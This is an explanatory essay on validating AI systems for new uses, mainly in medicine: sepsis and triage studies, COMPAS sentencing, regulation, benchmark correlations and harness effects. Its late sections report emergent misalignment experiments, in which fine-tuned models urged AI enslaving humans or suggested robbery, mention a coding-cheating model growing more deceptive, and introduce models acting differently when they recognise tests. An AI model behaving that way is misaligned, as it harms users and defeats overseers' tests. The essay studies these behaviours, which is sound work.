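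Sometimes the maker tests its software on the new group itself. Pearl, whose software reads dental X-rays, obtained a separate clearance for a paediatric version in May 2025. In other cases a warning may be enough. Davis describes *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), a case about a surgical robot without AI. The manual warned surgeons not to use the robot to remove an obese patient's prostate, but one did, and the patient had serious complications. Washington's Supreme Court held that the maker had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon. The same duty could apply to AI devices, but a company can give such a warning only if it knows which patients its software fails on.

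### One detector in two clinics

A tool can become much less useful in a new clinic even if it works as well as before. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it raises an alarm for 90% of the people who have a disease, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it raises no alarm for 90% of the people who don't.

A specialist clinic uses the detector on 1,000 patients, of whom 200 (20%) have the disease. The detector raises an alarm for 180 of those 200 and for 80 of the 800 without the disease, so 180 of its 260 alarms (69%) are correct.

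Then a family doctor uses it on 1,000 of her patients, of whom only 1% have the disease. It raises an alarm for 9 of the 10 who are ill and for 99 of the 990 who are not. Now 9 of its 108 alarms, or 8%, are right.

The detector would still score 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on its original test, so this is not model drift. But the family doctor has to follow up 12 alarms to find one ill patient, while the specialists found two ill patients for every three alarms. The detector would need a specificity of about 99.6% for her alarms to be right as often as theirs.

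The tool is more useful to the family doctor when it raises no alarm. Only one of the 892 patients it passes as healthy has the disease, compared with 20 of the 740 it passes at the specialist clinic. It might therefore work well in family practice for ruling out the disease. But that would be a different use, and someone would have to check that it is safe to send those patients home.

The example also assumes that sensitivity stays the same, which is optimistic because patients in a specialist clinic often have more advanced disease, which is easier to see. If sensitivity fell to 70% among the family doctor's milder cases, the detector would miss three of her ten ill patients, and fewer than 7% of its alarms would be right.

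### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built a model that predicts sepsis from a patient's record. The company developed the model with data from three health systems, and hundreds of hospitals later used it.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a patient who developed sepsis than to one who didn't. It did so 63% of the time, compared with 76% to 83% in Epic's own figures and 50% for random guessing.

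Sepsis occurred in 7% of the hospital stays. At the alert threshold the researchers used, the model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%, and only 12% of its alerts were right. Sepsis is uncommon enough that, with the same specificity, even a model that caught 90% of cases would have been right in only about 28% of its alerts. But the rarity of sepsis can't explain why the model missed two-thirds of the patients who had it.

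Epic's figures and Michigan's may differ partly because Epic had used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. Michigan is also only one hospital system, and the model may have done better elsewhere. Each hospital would have had to check for itself, but most had installed the model without doing so. Epic disputed the findings, but the news outlet STAT reported in 2022 that the company had overhauled the model and was advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

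### A risk score in the courtroom

While Epic's model kept the same task when it moved to new hospitals, people began to use the same COMPAS output for a different decision. COMPAS is a statistical score, simpler than most modern AI, that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. Northpointe built it to help corrections officials decide on matters such as treatment and supervision. In Wisconsin, the scores also began to appear in the reports that judges read before sentencing.

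Eric Loomis pleaded guilty there to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned this when he sentenced Loomis to six years in prison, and Loomis appealed. He argued, among other things, that he could not challenge the score's accuracy because Northpointe kept its method secret.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge had other reasons for it besides the COMPAS score. The court noted that Northpointe had not developed COMPAS for sentencing. It allowed judges to consider the score, but not to use it to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required reports that include the score to carry warnings, for example that nobody had yet validated COMPAS on Wisconsin's population. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

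Even a perfectly accurate score would not have been validated for sentencing. A parole officer who knows that a man is likely to offend again can see him more often. A judge also has to consider how serious the crime was and how much the man was to blame, and COMPAS measures neither. So a good prediction of reoffending is much stronger evidence for how closely to supervise someone than for how long to imprison him.

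The court's warnings are better than nothing, but a judge who reads that nobody has validated a score in her state still doesn't know whether to discount it slightly or ignore it.

### Where TORTUS and Numan would cross into a new use

Participants in the MHRA's February 2026 workshop also thought that disclaimers were not enough to keep AI products within their intended purpose. The workshop was part of the AI Airlock, a programme in which the regulator and manufacturers explore the rules for AI medical devices. The participants came from companies, the health service, universities and the regulator, and their views are not MHRA policy. They discussed two products built on large language models and tried to identify when each would acquire a new use.

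TORTUS, the note-taking software, would reach that point when it began to help with diagnosis. Writing down a patient's statement that his chest hurts when he climbs stairs is record-keeping, but also suggesting that the doctor consider angina would be a new use.

Cases in between are harder to classify. TORTUS already selects information that seems clinically relevant, so it can influence a diagnosis by leaving a symptom out. The participants pointed out that a mistake about an allergy is more serious than most other mistakes in a summary, and that errors could do more harm as TORTUS becomes more closely connected to patients' electronic records. This kind of product has no established benchmarking standards.

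TORTUS could also drift without gaining any new feature. Its safety depends partly on doctors checking the notes, and the participants worried that doctors will check less carefully as it proves more accurate. Suppose it makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 notes and doctors catch 90% of these errors at first. A million consultations would then leave 100 serious errors in patients' records. If doctors come to trust TORTUS and catch only half, the same software would leave 500, and testing the software alone would not reveal the increase.

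The second product is Nu, a health coach that users talk to, made by the digital healthcare company Numan. Numan presents it as a wellness tool, so it does not count as a medical device. The company plans to add personal explanations of blood test results. The participants thought Nu might become a medical device once it interprets an individual's results to diagnose, manage or treat a condition, or once Numan claims it can.

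The participants felt that "You have this disease" would probably make a product a medical device but that "You may have this disease" would not, because it leaves the decision to the user. This seems a poor place to draw the line, because a worried user may react to both sentences the same way and a company could avoid regulation by adding one word. It also fits badly with the MHRA's summary of the rules, under which even an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis when a product is for lay users. The participants themselves said that what a product does and the risks it poses should matter more than what its maker says it is for.

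Whether advice is medical can depend as much on the user's circumstances as on the wording. Advice to walk 10,000 steps a day is ordinary lifestyle advice for most people, but the participants thought it could be medical advice for someone taking a drug for obesity. Nu could therefore be a wellness tool for one user and a medical device for another, even if it gave them the same answer.

The participants recommended that companies build limits into their products, for example by blocking diagnostic answers in tools not meant for diagnosis. But they noted that if Nu refuses to explain a blood test, the user can paste the results into a general-purpose chatbot, which may have no such limits.

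## General-purpose AI systems with no approved use

More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about their health each week, according to OpenAI figures in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. FDA has apparently authorised no such chatbot, so it is unclear whether this use is off-label, since the term applies only to products that have a label.

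A doctor can learn from Exemplin's label which use FDA judged the evidence good enough to support. A chatbot's developer usually publishes a usage policy, a statement of the product's purpose, and test results, which partly serve the same function. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her chest pain could be a heart attack. Whether her question is off-label depends on which of these documents counts as the label.

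### Three candidates for a label

Users accept OpenAI's usage policy when they sign up. The version published in October 2025 forbids them to use its services to provide tailored medical advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. A company that sold chatbot consultations and employed no doctor would break this rule. The woman probably doesn't, since she isn't providing advice to anyone, but the wording leaves some doubt. The policy is also a poor guide to the evidence for a particular use, because OpenAI can forbid a task that its models do well, to avoid legal risk, and permit one that nobody has tested.

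Many developers also publish a model card, a short document that describes a model and often its intended use. In its card for Llama 3 (2024), Meta says the chat version is intended for "assistant-like chat" in English. That description covers almost any conversation, so it doesn't settle whether the woman's question is an intended use.

OpenAI is more specific about ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT where users can connect their medical records and fitness apps. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) lists uses such as understanding test results, preparing for appointments and comparing insurance plans, and describes the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". This is the closest thing to a drug's indication that developers publish. But according to Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data*, OpenAI's marketing material showed users asking for ways to relieve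 symptoms, which most people would call treatment.

The tests cover more than the statement of purpose does. OpenAI evaluates the model behind ChatGPT Health with HealthBench, a set of health conversations in which the model's responses are scored against criteria written by doctors. One criterion is whether the model sends people to a doctor when they need one, so OpenAI tests the kind of question the woman asked, even though her use is off-label according to the statement of purpose.

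Test results are the best of the three candidates because only they are evidence that the product works. But FDA decides whether Exemplin's trials were good enough, whereas OpenAI chooses its own tests and decides what score is sufficient. A list of tests also doesn't set a clear limit on which uses count as tested. If a model does well on 5,000 varied health questions, nobody has said how similar a new question must be for those results to cover it.

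More careful drafting would help only a little. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) describes a hypothetical language model that its maker has adapted to look for lung cancer on chest X-rays. A family doctor gives it a new use by typing one sentence, asking it to rule out a lung abscess instead, and it answers. When a doctor prescribes Exemplin for back pain, researchers can at least count the prescription later. *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Ong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) lists the inability to track off-label use among the main obstacles to monitoring language models.

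The term "off-label" makes sense for a language model with one stated medical purpose. For a general chatbot, it is more useful to ask who has tested it on a given kind of question and whether the tests included real users.

### The Oxford study

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots in a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as one in which a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The three doctors agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

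The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Everyone had to choose a course of action and name the conditions they had in mind. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models with no participant involved.

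| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one while talking to a participant | Chose the right action when tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants who used these models did much worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. For example, if a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have.

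Some of the loss occurred because participants didn't give the models all the facts. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and in seven of those 16 the participant supplied more of it later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

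More of the loss came afterwards, between the models' suggestions and the participants' final answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations on average, but participants left at least half of these conditions out of their final answers. A model typically suggested two conditions, and only 34% of suggestions were right. Of the conditions participants listed, 39% were right, so they chose hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

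Ordinary tests would not have predicted this. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and the scores were another poor surrogate. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a scenario in which fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients, which named a relevant condition 61% of the time but did poorly on different scenarios than people did. Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, argues in mivision's *AI health chatbots risky* (2026) that AI systems need testing with real users just as new medicines need clinical trials.

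The study has limits. Participants were paid £2.25 to act out an illness they didn't have, and someone with a real, frightening headache might describe it more fully or less clearly. The scenarios involved common conditions, for which internet search works well. The chatbots made people worse at explaining what might be wrong, but not at deciding where to seek care. The data date from August to October 2024, so the models are now old.

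### What newer models have shown

Nobody seems to have repeated the Oxford study with models from 2026. The closest study is *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), in which Google researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of an AI agent that discussed their own symptoms with them. One version was Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with almost no special instructions, so the user led the conversation. The other four got more information from the user, through follow-up questions or a longer conversation, before reaching a final list of possible diagnoses.

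The four interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the one that let the user lead, judged against the diagnoses participants later reported getting from a clinician. Whether the agent asked a doctor's standard questions or chose its own made little difference to accuracy. So developers can probably recover some of the information the Oxford participants left out by having the chatbot ask for it, as a doctor would.

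The researchers also asked clinicians to read 517 of the conversations and list their own five most likely diagnoses. Other clinicians, who didn't know which list was whose, found the right diagnosis more often on the AI's list (odds ratio 2.56). The comparison was a little unfair to the clinicians, who couldn't examine the patient or ask their own questions. More importantly, the study didn't measure whether participants understood or acted on the AI's diagnosis, which is where most of the loss occurred in Oxford.

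*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer product without any users. The researchers gave ChatGPT Health 60 written cases under 16 sets of conditions and asked how urgently each patient needed care. They reported that it underrated 52% of emergencies, for example by recommending that patients with a dangerous complication of diabetes see a doctor within a day or two. OpenAI replied in a statement quoted by Pulse Today that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

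Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, give some support to that reply. The 52% represents 33 of 64 answers, which covered only four emergency cases, two of severe asthma and two of the diabetes complication. The original test also made the model choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. The researchers ran the same four cases on six early-2026 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the original format, the models underrated the emergency in 17% of answers. The figure rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely. It was 21% when the models read the patient's words but had to answer with a letter.

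Much of that change came from the scoring, not from ordinary conversation making the models more dangerous. Every free-text answer that counted as a failure told the patient to get care the same day, but the scale had no category between "now" and "within 24–48 hours". Many answers also told the patient to go to hospital if she noticed some further sign, which a single-message test can't follow up. In a separate experiment on one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely.

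Fraile Navarro and his colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health, so these results don't vindicate it. They do show that a user can learn little from a score unless her conversation resembles the test. If changing the answer format alone can move a model from 0 to 25 out of 25, a test result is evidence about the model in that format, much as Exemplin's trials are evidence about 20 mg for six weeks.

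### What OpenAI says it has validated

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) provides more evidence. OpenAI asked doctors to write answers to typical health questions, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other doctors then compared these with answers from several models, reviewing 3,500 answers in all. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users, above both the doctors and the older models. It was also less likely than the doctors to miss a warning sign or fail to ask for more information when needed.

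OpenAI also monitors real conversations for possible factual errors. It says the share of health answers with at least one flagged error fell by 71% in two months. It did not publish the rate itself, so the fall could have been from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%.

All these figures come from OpenAI, which sells the product, and they measure the quality of the answers, not whether users act on them. OpenAI's evidence is carefully built and goes well beyond exam questions, but it includes no published trial of what users decide.

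When ChatGPT Health became widely available in the United States in the summer of 2026, an OpenAI executive told reporters that its latest models recommend emergency care more than 99% of the time when they should and avoid unnecessary emergency referrals 99% of the time. Suppose that 300 million people each ask one health question a week and that one in 1,000 of them, or 300,000, is having an emergency. A model that was right exactly 99% of the time on both measures would refer 297,000 of those 300,000 people to emergency care and miss 3,000. It would also refer about 3 million people who didn't need to go, so only 9% of its referrals would be right.

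The real number of needless referrals is probably much lower, because a test like OpenAI's presumably includes many borderline cases, whereas few people who ask ChatGPT about vitamins will be sent to hospital. The 99% therefore depends on which cases the testers chose, and would be hard to apply to ChatGPT's users without knowing how similar their questions are to those cases.

OpenAI also found it hard to confine health conversations to one part of ChatGPT. In January it put ChatGPT Health in a separate space with its own memory and extra privacy protection. More than 70% of early users kept having health conversations in the ordinary chat, according to Fierce Healthcare. The company responded by letting users bring their health records into all their conversations. This was probably more convenient, but it removed the clearest separation between health questions and other uses.

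### Advice that disclaimers don't prevent

Telling a chatbot not to act like a medical device may not work either. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether two popular language models would give the kind of advice that would make software a medical device under FDA's rules. Both readily did so across a range of simulated clinical situations. According to Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety*, they did so even when the researchers told them not to, and most often in emergencies.

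Emergencies are the hard case for a ban on device-like advice, because the ban can conflict with safety. Someone who describes crushing chest pain needs to be told to call an ambulance. A model that gave only general information about the heart would give a worse answer, even though it would comply better with the ban.

Chatbots can also spread off-label uses of drugs. Lopez-Martinez (2024), in *Guardrails for avoiding harmful medical product recommendations and off-label promotion*, put 14,300 artificial questions about 35 medicines with known off-label uses to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. An automatic checker found off-label uses, such as quetiapine for insomnia, in 15.4% of the answers. Lopez-Martinez calls this off-label promotion, although the comparison is loose because a chatbot has no drug to sell. But chatbots resemble the informal talk among doctors that helped to spread trazodone,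 except that they reach patients directly.

### Responsibility under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use intended by its provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Regulators can look for evidence of that use in advertisements and technical documents as well as in the instructions. A disclaimer is therefore not conclusive if the company's marketing shows a different intended use.

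Most of the Act's strict duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, which include most AI software that counts as a medical device. Ong and colleagues say it is unclear whether a general language model without a clear medical purpose counts as a medical device. An application that another company builds on the model for a medical purpose does count. Definitions also differ between countries. The same researchers judge that software for writing up consultations, like the TORTUS product in the AI Airlock, is not a medical device in the United States, but probably is one in the UK and possibly in the EU.

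Article 25 of the Act covers anyone who gives a system a new purpose. If a hospital sets up a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients doctors should see first, a use on the Act's high-risk list, it legally becomes the system's provider. The hospital must then manage the risks, document the system and show that it meets the Act's requirements. The original developer must supply the information and technical access the hospital needs to do this, unless the developer had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

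This rule is much stricter than the one for drugs. An American doctor who prescribes Exemplin for back pain doesn't have to show that it works, but the hospital has to produce evidence for its new use. The rule also gives developers a reason to put broad exclusions in their documents, since one sentence can relieve them of the duty to help.

Article 25 gives little protection to the woman with chest pain. The Act defines a deployer as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, but excludes personal, non-professional use, so she isn't one. If the developer maintains that its chatbot is not for diagnosis, then formally nobody has changed its purpose or taken on the duty to test it for her use.

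The Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document which tasks a model is intended for and what their usage policy allows, which are two of the three candidates for a label. Developers must give these documents to regulators on request and to companies that build on the model, but they need not publish them.

An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Until then, the hospital's duties come mainly from the older law on medical devices. OpenAI excluded users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK when it launched ChatGPT Health in January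 2026, but gave no reason in its announcement.

### The American rules on decision support

In the United States, software intended to diagnose or treat disease is a medical device, but Congress has exempted some software that helps clinicians make decisions. To qualify, the software must advise a health professional and let her check the reasons for its advice, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software. It also must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.

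FDA relaxed its interpretation of this exemption in January 2026, when it revised its guidance on clinical decision support. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a doctor one specific recommendation instead of a list of options was generally a device. FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This could help a company that sells a chatbot to hospitals if doctors can follow the chatbot's reasoning, which they may not have time to do in an emergency.

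The exemption doesn't cover advice to patients. A consumer chatbot must stay outside the definition of a device in some other way, such as by promoting a healthy lifestyle or having no medical intended use. That is why the words "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" are important to OpenAI. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that the words don't describe the product, because the intended use of ChatGPT Health includes diagnosing people from their symptoms. They say this makes it an unregulated medical device and that FDA should intervene.

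American law gives some support for treating OpenAI's models as medical devices, because regulators can look past the company's wording to its marketing, or to its own tests of whether the models recognise emergencies. Under a 2021 FDA rule, a company's knowledge of off-label use is not enough to prove intent. That rule might not help OpenAI, since it concerns products that FDA has already authorised or exempted and that health professionals use. OpenAI could reply that people have long looked up their symptoms in books and search engines, which FDA does not treat as devices. That comparison is weaker for a chatbot that reads someone's blood results and tells her what to do next.

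A court may rule on part of this question before FDA does. In the summer of 2026, a man in Florida sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT's advice had delayed his treatment for a life-threatening blood clot in the lung. He is seeking damages and a court order halting ChatGPT Health until independent evaluators find it safe. An OpenAI executive responded that treating chatbots as the only factor oversimplifies people's medical decisions. The Oxford study supports her on that point, but it also implies that OpenAI can't show its product is safe by testing the model alone.

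## How far a test in one domain predicts an AI system's behaviour in another

Exemplin's success against depression is no reason to expect it to relieve back pain. This kind of inference looks stronger for AI models, because a model that does well at mathematics usually does well at programming and science questions too. If the ability behind these results is general, evidence from one task is also evidence about others. Giving a model an untested task would then require less extrapolation than prescribing a drug off-label.

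### How one number can summarise many tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score and compare models. If five models rank in the same order on benchmarks in mathematics, coding and law, a single number for each model could summarise most of the information in the fifteen scores.

Real scores are less tidy, so researchers use factor analysis, which psychologists developed to study human abilities, with models in place of people. As *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains, the method separates the variation that the tests share from the variation specific to each one. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. It then finds a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation.

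In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the research group Epoch AI applied principal component analysis to scores on benchmarks created since 2023. The first component captured about half of the variation. The main benchmarks all counted positively towards it with fairly similar weights, although they ranged from graduate-level science questions to repairing software. The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored higher on it if they did well at tasks that involve operating a computer over many steps, and lower if they did well at vision or very hard mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models scored highest on this component, which explains the title. The remaining components looked like noise.

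Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found a single general factor across ten benchmarks when they analysed 156 models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that in psychology "general intelligence" refers to such correlations between abilities, not simply to having many of them. But the number of factors an analysis finds can depend on which tests it includes. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that one earlier team found three factors where another found only one, and argues that such results mean little unless the tests cover the relevant abilities. Epoch AI also filled in missing scores with estimates based on similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

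Even a large common factor has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep explanation, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In the contingent one, the abilities are separate, and models improve at many things together because developers work on many things at once. General competence would then come from separate work on each ability, much as imatinib needed a separate clinical programme for each cancer it was approved to treat.

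Benchmark scores would look roughly the same whether they reflect a deep ability or are contingent on developers' work in each domain. A deep ability would also help with a task that no developer has worked on, whereas under the contingent explanation there would be little reason to expect success. Epoch AI takes the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data is somewhat better evidence, though that training could also generalise well.

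### What a correlation leaves open

Suppose a hospital wants a model to check prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. No benchmark covers this task, but the hospital knows how several models scored on other tasks. How much do those scores help?

Epoch AI compared about fifteen benchmarks two at a time and found a median correlation of 0.73 between their rankings of models. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields. If models' scores on prescription checking had a correlation of 0.73 with their scores on an existing benchmark, the benchmark would account for about 53% of the variation in the prescription-checking scores (0.73 squared). But using it to predict those scores would reduce the typical error by only about a third, compared with guessing the average. If the scores had a standard deviation of 15 points, the predictions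 would still typically be wrong by about 10.

The correlation would probably be lower among the models the hospital is considering, which were released within a few months of each other. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, taller pupils know more words because they are older, but among the ten-year-olds height doesn't predict vocabulary well. Epoch AI warns of a similar effect in its own figures. One of its benchmarks covers models released from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart in time will rank in the same order on almost any test. If the benchmark scores of the hospital's models vary half as much as those in the original comparison, the standard correction for a narrower range reduces a correlation of 0.73 to about 0.47.

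A correlation also describes the order of the models, not how good any of them is. If every model scored exactly 50 points lower on prescription checking than on a medical exam, the correlation would be perfect, but a model with 95% on the exam would miss more than half of the dangerous combinations. Even a good score on the right subject may not be enough, since the people in the Oxford study did badly with chatbots that had passed exam questions on the same conditions.

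### Similar tasks, different scores

The hospital might reason that prescription checking is much like a task the model already does well. This is safer than relying on a general score, but tasks that seem almost identical to a person can be quite different for a model.

Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for ten models, most of them released in 2025. In one, the model had to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes it had already ruled out. GPT-5 scored 0.631 out of 1 when it saw the boxes as a picture, and 0.989 when the researchers added a text description that contained no new information. The eleven people who took the test did about equally well with pictures and with text.

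Another of the tests was to supply the missing piece of a pattern made of symbols. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 56% of these puzzles when it could choose from eight answers and 38.5% when it had to write the answer. GPT-5 solved 54% when choosing and 60.5% when writing. With 200 puzzles, chance could easily explain GPT-5's difference, but not Claude's. A small group of people scored about 43% when choosing and 44% when writing.

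A model's score sometimes changed when the same test was repeated. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three identical runs of the easier picture version of the box test, with a standard deviation of 0.38.

Newer models may well have closed these gaps, but the results still show the risk of judging a new use by its resemblance to an old one. Few people would have guessed that a model could track the boxes nearly perfectly in words but lose track of them in a picture. Medical AI has similar problems when the hospital or the patients change, as Epic's sepsis model did in Michigan.

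### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

A model can be tested only through a harness, the software that supplies its inputs, carries out its actions and determines what it retains from one step to the next. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and that particular harness together.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of simple turn-based games with no instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and people can solve all of the games. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports two scores for the model. It scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's internal reasoning between turns and condense long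 conversations.

The two scores also came from different settings for how much the model reasons before acting, so it helps to compare the harnesses at the same setting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score by about 36 points at maximum reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra did better with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The better runs were often cheaper too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar jump for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

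Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate progress. Many reports, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, still eight times Sol's score.

According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the tools its maker built for it. A hospital that reaches Astra through the company that supplies its patient records would need a third measurement, because what the model retains between steps would depend on that company's software, which ARC Prize has not tested. Drug approvals are limited in a similar way to some extent, because FDA's judgement of Exemplin covers a 20 mg tablet, and the same molecule could act quite differently if injected. But the tablet is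 the same in every hospital, whereas each software company may build a different harness.

Astra's near-perfect score is evidence mainly about games of this kind. ARC Prize says the games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, and it does not claim that the result shows human-level general intelligence.

### Training on one task can change conduct in others

All of these tests measure a system's ability, not its conduct, meaning what it does when it could do several things. A model that can find a dangerous combination of drugs can still fail to mention it, or claim to have checked a prescription it never opened.

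Experiments by Betley and colleagues, summarised in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), provide the clearest evidence that behaviour can spread between unrelated tasks. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples, in this case 6,000 artificial programming tasks with answers that contained security flaws. After fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, though it had rarely done so before.

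Betley and his colleagues then asked both models questions unrelated to programming. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. They call this emergent misalignment, because nothing in the training examples expressed such views. The researchers selected the questions, so the 20% is not a rate for ordinary conversation, but it is a large change in behaviour that a programming test would not have detected.

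Researchers at OpenAI repeated and extended the experiment (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They produced 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. They then asked each copy 44 questions likely to bring out bad behaviour. Training on wrong answers in any of the fields led to misaligned answers in general. For example, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct answers had no such effect, so the misalignment came from the content of the answers, not from fine-tuning itself. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are also the ones a company is most likely to overlook in its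 own training data.

Studies of other models have reported higher rates, but they used different questions and standards, so their rates can't be compared directly with the original 20%. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama 3.3 on risky financial advice raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports more than 40% for a much smaller model, OLMo 3, after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education.

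The effect is broad but uneven. OLMo 3 gave the most misaligned answers to questions about safety and harm, which were closest to its training, and fewer to questions about its outlook or everyday relationships. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the same unevenness. A tester who asked only a few questions could therefore miss the effect.

Wang and colleagues also found a pattern of internal activity, which they call a "toxic persona", that was active in all of the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models made such answers less common. This suggests that training on bad advice had strengthened a general tendency already present in the model.

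Flaws in training don't always spread to other behaviour. The strongest results come from data that researchers deliberately made wrong. When Wang and colleagues trained models on text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent. A model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks did not become broadly misaligned, though it did become more deceptive. About 200 good examples were enough to reverse the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

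Drugs can also have unexpected effects, as when a heart drug harms the lungs, but a trial has a fair chance of discovering them because patients report whatever troubles them and doctors record it. A benchmark records only a model's answers to a fixed set of questions. If a company fine-tunes a model to check prescriptions and then tests only that skill, it will not learn how the model now responds to a frightened patient.

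### When a model recognises the test

Betley and his colleagues could find the bad behaviour by asking more questions. That becomes harder if a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, matters most for tests of conduct.

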